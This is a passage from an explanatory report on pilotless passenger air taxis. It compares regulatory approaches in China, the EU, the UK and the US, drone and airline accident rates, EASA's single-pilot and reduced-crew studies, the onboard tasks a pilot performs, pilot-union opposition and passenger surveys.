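An international pilotless flight would also need permission from every country it crossed. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, requires this for aircraft flown without a pilot. For trips within one city, national rules matter far more. ICAO calls Part IV a first edition and plans further standards as the industry develops, so standards for passenger flights may come later.

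### Europe's certified category

The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. In the *open* category, small drones can fly without advance permission. In the *specific* category, the operator assesses the risk and normally asks a national authority to approve the flight. Carrying people always puts a flight in the *certified* category, which requires a certified aircraft, a certified operator and, where applicable, a licensed remote pilot.

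This makes it clearer than US law does that a company can't argue its air taxi is a low-risk drone because it flies only a short loop over a park. But the category mostly lists the approvals needed, and other rules have to supply the detailed requirements. In 2024, the EU adopted operating rules for air taxis with a pilot on board. A pilotless service would need other rules, particularly on who supervises the aircraft and what happens when the link fails.

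Europe and China have worked in nearly opposite orders. China's CAAC certified one aircraft first and then found that it still had operating questions to settle, but this approach produces experience sooner. The EU defined the category first, which gives manufacturers a better idea of the requirements they will have to meet, and European companies have mostly begun with piloted designs.

The United Kingdom kept the EU's three categories after Brexit, so carrying people without a pilot is a certified operation there too. The government's *Future of Flight Action Plan* (2024) aimed for piloted air taxi services first and a demonstration of pilotless passenger flight by 2030. A demonstration is a much smaller commitment than a regular service and would leave time to watch what happens in China. The Protector drone's certificate from Britain's military regulator doesn't help a civil operator,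 because it belongs to a separate system and covers an aircraft that carries no passengers.

### What the supervisor must be able to do

All three approaches keep a human involved, but they define that person's powers differently.

| Rules | What the person on the ground must be able to do | Position on pilotless passenger flights |
|---|---|---|
| China | Use the commands that the CAAC approved for the particular aircraft and ground station | One certified design; trial flights with invited passengers |
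| United States | Exercise final authority as pilot in command; for small drones, also be able to direct the aircraft | No dedicated operating rules |
| EU and UK | Monitor the aircraft's course and be able to change it | Certified category; operating rules incomplete |

EU law has the most specific definition of a remote pilot, which is someone who either works the controls or, during automatic flight, monitors the aircraft while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". The UK inherited this definition. A supervisor who can only watch would not qualify, but one who can order the aircraft to another landing site probably would, even without a control stick.

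"At any time" can't be quite literal, because a remote pilot can't change an aircraft's course while the link is lost. The phrase is also hard to apply to someone who supervises several aircraft. On a loose reading, a supervisor of 20 air taxis complies because they can redirect any one of them. On a strict reading, a supervisor who is busy with one emergency can't intervene in another, so even three aircraft per supervisor would be doubtful. Regulators will have to choose between these readings or write a more exact rule.

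China avoids the problem by judging one system at a time. This flexible approach let the CAAC move quickly, but other companies and the public learn little about what it considered sufficient. In the United States, the FAA could settle the question through Wisk's type certificate and the conditions on its operator certificate. The FAA would then have to reconcile the supervisor's role, which is limited to a few high-level commands, with the pilot in command's final responsibility for the flight.

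A more useful requirement would list the commands that must work in each phase of flight and set a maximum time for a supervisor to give them while handling the rest of the fleet. The limit could be fairly long in cruise, but in the last minute before landing it might have to be so short that it would be better to require the aircraft to manage without a supervisor.

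## What changes when people are on board

The case for carrying passengers the way armed forces fly drones rests on four premises:

1. Remote crews already fly large aircraft routinely.
2. Engineers and operators can bring the remaining risk down to civil levels.
3. No task on board needs a pilot.
4. Passengers will accept it.

If all four are true, a company can make money carrying people in an aircraft that nobody on board can fly. The first is true, since Reapers had flown more than 2.6 million hours by September 2021. The other three are much less certain. The fourth concerns business more than safety, because a safe aircraft may still attract no passengers.

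### Comparing accident rates

Accidents destroyed 1.61 Reapers per 100,000 flight hours. Airlines usually give their accident rates per flight instead. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, airlines worldwide had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, compared with one in 2023, so an average over several years is more reliable than a single year's figure. From 2021 to 2025, IATA counted an average of 1.27 accidents per million flights, and Connecting Travel reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights.

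The table converts these rates to hours by assuming that the average airline flight lasts two and a half hours. The charter figure is a rough estimate based on US accident statistics for small aircraft with a pilot on board. Electric air taxis have carried too few passengers to have a meaningful rate.

| Aircraft | What the rate counts | Rate per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper, fiscal 2001–2021 | Destroyed aircraft | 1.61 |
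| US charter and air taxi flights, recent years | All accidents | Roughly 1 |
| Airlines worldwide, 2021–2025 | All accidents | 0.05 |
| Airlines worldwide, 2021–2025 | Fatal accidents | 0.007 |

This comparison understates the Reaper's relative risk, because it counts only destroyed Reapers but includes charter and airline accidents that only damaged the aircraft. The Air Force lost Reapers about 30 times as often per hour as airlines had accidents of any kind. The gap is much narrower between the Reaper and small charter aircraft, which an air taxi would compete with more directly.

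Safety comparisons also depend on whether one counts hours or flights. The imaginary fleet of 100 air taxis would make about 1.1 million ten-minute flights a year, or 182,500 flight hours. At the Reaper's hourly rate, it would lose about three aircraft a year. The company could truthfully say it was "as safe as an airline" if it matched the airlines' fatal accident rate either per hour or per flight, but it would have a fatal accident about once in 77 years in the first case and about once every five years in the second.

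Supporters of pilotless flight can reply that much of the Reaper's accident rate has little to do with remote control. The aircraft has one engine, and the Air Force accepts risks that an airline would not. The service's whole fleet, which is mostly crewed, lost 0.58 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). That is more than ten times the airlines' rate for all accidents. An air taxi with several motors and short, familiar routes should do much better than a Reaper.

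But nobody knows how much better. CBP flies in peacetime but probably lost aircraft more often than the Air Force, and human mistakes started three of its five accidents. Airlines achieved their low accident rate with two pilots on board, and accident statistics don't show how many crashes those pilots prevented. The drone record can't establish the second premise, though it may be true.

### What "one in a billion" means

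Aircraft designers sort failures by their effects. Under the usual rules for airliners, a *catastrophic* failure condition is one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board. Its probability must not exceed about one in a billion per flight hour. A *major* condition, which makes the crew's work noticeably harder and reduces safety margins, may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours.

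Regulators reached the figure of one in a billion by working backwards. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That left one accident per ten million hours for all system failures combined. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally:

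(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The Reaper's loss rate is about 16,000 times the one-in-a-billion target, but the two numbers measure different things. The loss rate counts accidents from every cause, including pilot error, bad weather and poor maintenance. The target covers only one failure condition at a time and leaves out human mistakes. It is also a prediction engineers make before the aircraft enters service. An airliner could meet the target for all 100 conditions and still fly into a mountain because its crew misread a chart.

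Removing the pilot from on board turns some mistakes that would have counted as pilot error into failures of the aircraft's own systems, and it makes some other failures more serious. If an airliner's computers lose their speed readings, for example, the pilots can set a known engine power and nose angle while they work out what is wrong. On an aircraft with no pilot on board, the same failure might be catastrophic unless the computer can do this too. A failure reclassified from major to catastrophic has to be made 10,000 times rarer.

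No company can prove by flying that it meets the target. By the rule of three, it would have to fly three billion hours without the failure, which would take the fleet of 100 air taxis more than 16,000 years. Engineers instead test individual parts and analyze how they could fail together. This works only if they have thought of the important failures. Software is a particular problem because it fails from design mistakes rather than wear, so regulators mostly check how carefully the company wrote and tested it.

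Small aircraft have traditionally faced looser standards. Europe allows one pilot on some small commercial aircraft partly because a crash would kill fewer people, according to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study of single-pilot airliners. The small number of passengers could justify the same allowance for a two-seat air taxi, but the taxi would also fly over a city many times a day.

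### No empty place to crash

A crew that can't save a drone can still put it down in the sea or in open desert, as CBP did off San Diego and the Air Force did in August 2025. This protects people on the ground, and no one is on board to be hurt.

Deliberately crashing an aircraft can't keep everyone safe when there are passengers on board. Drone failures that cost the Air Force money would put lives at risk on a passenger flight, so the designer has to prevent many more of them.

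Passengers can survive a landing away from a runway. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 leaving New York, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger and first officer Jeffrey Skiles landed it on the Hudson River without any deaths (Fortune, 2022). The landing is a good argument for having skilled pilots on board, though a computer that detected the failure at once might have been able to return to a runway. When investigators later had pilots repeat the flight in a simulator, some reached a runway by turning back immediately, but an attempt that began after a more realistic delay of 35 seconds failed.

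The computer would also need to know which places were safe to land in. A park may be empty on Tuesday morning and full on Saturday afternoon. If the only open ground has people on it, someone has to weigh the risk to the passengers against the risk to the people below. A pilot on board sees the ground and decides at the time, but if an air taxi has lost its link, its designers and regulators have in effect made the decision months earlier.

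### Europe's study of smaller crews

The best evidence about what a pilot does on board comes from a more modest proposal, to fly airliners with fewer pilots. Airliners have at least two pilots, and usually more on long flights so that some can rest. Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about two ways of using fewer. In *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. In *single-pilot operations* (SiPO), one pilot would fly the whole trip.

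EASA commissioned a study to find out whether either could be as safe as today's two-pilot flights. Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The first officer flew alone while the captain waited outside. In one scenario, a passenger's medical condition got worse, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The captain returned about two minutes after the first officer called for help, but was supposed to stay out of the decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow time for waking up properly.

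All nine first officers worked through the hydraulic failure procedures correctly on their own, but deciding where to land was harder. In eight of the 18 runs, they diverted without waiting for the captain, and four of those crews later changed airports. One had chosen Lisbon despite a strong tailwind on the only available runway direction, and the airport later closed because of the wind. Another pilot put off the decision and kept flying towards Iceland, away from closer airports in the British Isles.

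The captains also found it hard to wait. In 11 of the 18 runs, they broke the 15-minute rule, often by helping with calculations. These captains had not slept, and a sleepy captain might have been less useful.

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested five crews who arrived at a simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning. Each captain later flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit. For three crews, the researchers interrupted the rest after 67 minutes with a simulated closure of the destination airport, and started an engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the fire 40 minutes after the end of a full rest period.

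The two groups dealt with the fire equally quickly. But one of the three woken pilots didn't feel fit to act, so the captain did everything alone. The researchers had hoped to test ten crews twice each but could not recruit enough, so the equal response times are weak evidence that waking suddenly is harmless. Earlier studies found that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two alert pilots. This is different from finding that eMCO is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several new systems meant to replace the second pilot's help, so the researchers couldn't judge those systems.

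EASA lists five main concerns about leaving one pilot at the controls: incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the lack of cross-checks, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. All except the lack of cross-checks exist because the pilot is human. An aircraft with no pilot doesn't have these four problems on board, and a tired supervisor on the ground can hand over to a colleague more easily. The lack of cross-checks affects aircraft with one pilot and aircraft with none. When a lone first officer chose the wrong airport, the captain could still correct the mistake, but if a computer makes a bad choice and the link has failed, there may be nobody to correct it.

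For air taxis, the alternative to a remote supervisor is usually one pilot on board. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US figures from the 1980s on pilots who became incapacitated. In 32 cases on charter and similar flights, 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. In each of the 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely.

Sudden medical incapacitation is rare, though. At the reported rate of 0.45 cases per ten million flight hours, the fleet of 100 air taxis would have one in about 120 years. Partial incapacitation, which apparently includes severe tiredness, is far more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours. At that rate the fleet would have one case a day, although pilots on ten-minute flights in daylight would presumably be less tired than long-haul crews.

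A single-pilot airliner has to cope if that pilot collapses, so according to Rutten and colleagues it would need to fly, choose an airport and land by itself. The pilot would mainly be there to make decisions in situations nobody had foreseen. This may be the most useful thing a pilot adds, but also the hardest to test before the aircraft enters service.

### The jobs on board

Smoke is a good example, because the first sign may be a smell. Rutten and colleagues explain that pilots often find the source by switching off part of the electrical or air system and seeing whether the smoke changes. The procedures branch at each step, and the pilot may have to follow them in an oxygen mask and goggles. An air taxi can carry smoke detectors and isolate faulty equipment automatically. Passengers can also tell the supervisor what they smell, if the voice link works. On a ten-minute flight, the response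 will usually be to land at once, which is much simpler than finding the source of smoke over an ocean.

If a passenger falls ill, the pilot's main job is to decide where to land. Cabin crew and other passengers give first aid, and airline pilots already get medical advice from the ground. A remote supervisor could get the same advice and choose where to land. But an air taxi has no cabin crew, so if a passenger travelling alone loses consciousness, the supervisor may need a camera or sensor to find out.

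On airliners, cabin crew usually deal with disruptive passengers while the pilots stay behind a locked door. In a small piloted air taxi, an aggressive passenger could reach the pilot. Taking the pilot and controls out of the cabin prevents that attack but leaves the other passengers alone with the attacker. Cameras would help the supervisor see what was happening, and an early landing would bring help, but no crew member could physically intervene in the air.

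Evacuation is probably the hardest of these jobs to do remotely. On an airliner, the pilots normally shut down the engines and order the evacuation, and trained cabin crew open the exits and direct people out. After a hard landing in an air taxi, somebody has to make sure the rotors have stopped, decide which side is safe and help a child or an injured passenger out of a seat belt. A crash may also have broken the link. The aircraft could stop its rotors and play recorded instructions automatically, and two or four passengers cause less confusion than 200. But a passenger who needs help getting out would have to rely on strangers or wait for the fire brigade.

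Some faults are not reported by any sensor. Rutten and colleagues consider a believable but wrong reading, such as a false position from GPS spoofing, especially hard to detect. A pilot who sees the river on the wrong side of the aircraft may realise that something is wrong. Engineers can give the computer a camera to make the same comparison, but only if they anticipate that fault.

An incident in Austin, Texas, in February 2023 shows how a pilot can notice something outside the normal procedure. A FedEx crew was landing in freezing fog, with visibility of about an eighth of a mile, while a Southwest Boeing 737 was taking off from the same runway. The NTSB's *Closing Remarks before the Airline Pilots Association International Air Safety Forum* explains that pilots on this kind of approach only need to watch their instruments. AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*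 reports that the FedEx first officer spotted the 737 and abandoned the landing, narrowly avoiding a collision.

An automatic landing system that only followed the runway beam would have continued the landing. But the 737 was broadcasting its position, and a well-designed computer could have used that signal to break off the landing even earlier. A human controller had also helped create the danger by clearing both aircraft. The incident is strong evidence that a landing system needs some way to check the runway, but weaker evidence that only a person on board can do it.

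The third premise is therefore more plausible for a short air taxi flight than for a long airline flight, where landing immediately is often impossible. Even on a short flight, somebody has to do most of these jobs, and a company that removes the pilot has to say who will do them.

### Does a pilot who shares the danger take more care?

Some passengers trust a pilot partly because the pilot will die too if the aircraft crashes. A pilot on board might refuse to take off in doubtful weather when a supervisor in an office, under pressure to keep to the timetable, would approve the flight.

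Most errors don't come from a lack of concern, so pilots whose own lives are at stake still skip checklists, overlook levers in the wrong position, and fly into hills. Being on board can also make a pilot less able to help. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people on the aircraft typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, while a supervisor on the ground can still think clearly.

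A few pilots have wanted to die, so sharing their passengers' danger did not deter them. On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A second pilot could have helped only from inside the cockpit.

A pilotless air taxi has no cockpit for a hijacker to enter, but a malicious supervisor or a hacker might be able to send commands to several aircraft. The company could limit the damage by letting supervisors choose only between approved routes and landing sites. This would stop someone from ordering an aircraft into a hillside, but it would also stop an honest supervisor from using an unapproved field when no approved site was within reach. The company could grant wider powers when a second supervisor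 consents, though getting that consent would take time.

It would be hard to measure whether sharing the danger makes pilots more careful, because remote pilots and pilots on board differ in so many other ways. The argument that it does gives some reason to watch how companies pressure their supervisors, but it isn't a strong reason to require a pilot on board.

### Pilot unions and manufacturers

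Pilot unions strongly oppose smaller crews. *Multiplying Engagement* (2026), by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents pilots in the United States and Canada, traces the European proposal to Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault. ALPA regards the proposal as a way to cut costs. The European Cockpit Association thinks eMCO is meant to let airlines stretch pilots' working hours and that single-pilot flights would come next. In 2022, the international pilots' federation told ICAO that nothing had proved safer than having a second pilot who is rested, qualified and physically present.

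In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined their campaign, bringing in cabin crew, air traffic controllers and engineers. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload in an emergency and can take over from each other.

The manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of cruise. They propose systems that would monitor the pilot for drowsiness or incapacitation, simplify the pilot's work and keep the aircraft stable until the resting pilot returned. Airbus has said it wants to preserve the pilot's role.

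Both sides have money at stake, as unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft that cost less to fly. The European study mostly supports the unions on cross-checking. It found that the economic benefit would probably be small unless regulators also relaxed limits on working hours, and it found no sign that they planned to, so the ECA's suspicion is understandable but unproven. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* makes the broader claim that no remote pilot can match an onboard crew's training. That is less convincing, because an airline captain who moves to a ground station keeps that training and loses only the view and feel of the aircraft.

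Regulators have become more cautious about smaller crews. In January 2025, EASA delayed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After a study, the agency turned to testing new cockpit technology on flights that still have two pilots. A bipartisan group of US senators asked the FAA to oppose extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) internationally (ALPA, 2025). In September 2026, the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

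Automation research has continued. Airbus's research subsidiary finished a three-year project in 2026 that spent 500 hours testing automated help for pilots during ground operations, according to Comoglio's *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (2026). Another Airbus project, Dragonfly, may stay at the research stage for years because regulators don't support smaller crews, according to Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*. Technology that first helps two pilots could still end up in a pilotless aircraft, and by then crews would have found some of its faults.

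### Would passengers get in?

Most people say they would rather have a pilot on board. In a poll commissioned by the pilots' union ALPA, 79% of respondents said they would feel less safe on a remotely operated plane, and 73% said they would never feel comfortable without two pilots on the flight deck. ALPA campaigns against smaller crews, so its figures call for some caution. But the bank UBS, which had no stake in pilots' jobs, found similar reluctance when it surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017. In that survey, 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight, and only 17% said they were likely to.

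Surveys are a poor guide to what people will do. People already buy tickets on small commercial aircraft with one pilot, and many of them probably never think about it, although ALPA predicts that passengers won't fly with an airline that has only one pilot in the cockpit, even at lower fares.

Driverless cars are a closer comparison. In early 2025, the American Automobile Association found that about six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in one and only 13% would trust it, yet that spring Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. A new service can fill its seats with the minority who like the idea. If 17% of people in a metropolitan area of five million were willing to fly without a pilot, an air taxi service there would have 850,000 potential customers. A fleet of 100 four-seat air taxis, each making 30 flights a day, would have 12,000 daily seats to fill.

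Air taxis might still have more trouble winning over passengers than driverless cars. A nervous passenger can have a car pull over, but not an aircraft, and people may decide not to board when they see the empty front seat. EHang's high satisfaction scores come from employees and invited guests who had already agreed to fly, so they are weak evidence of how other people would react.

Passengers' willingness to fly would also depend on the accident record. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, many travellers told pollsters they would avoid the aircraft, but airlines have since filled it again. Air taxis may not recover in the same way, because passengers often don't know which type of airliner they have booked but would know that their air taxi had no pilot.
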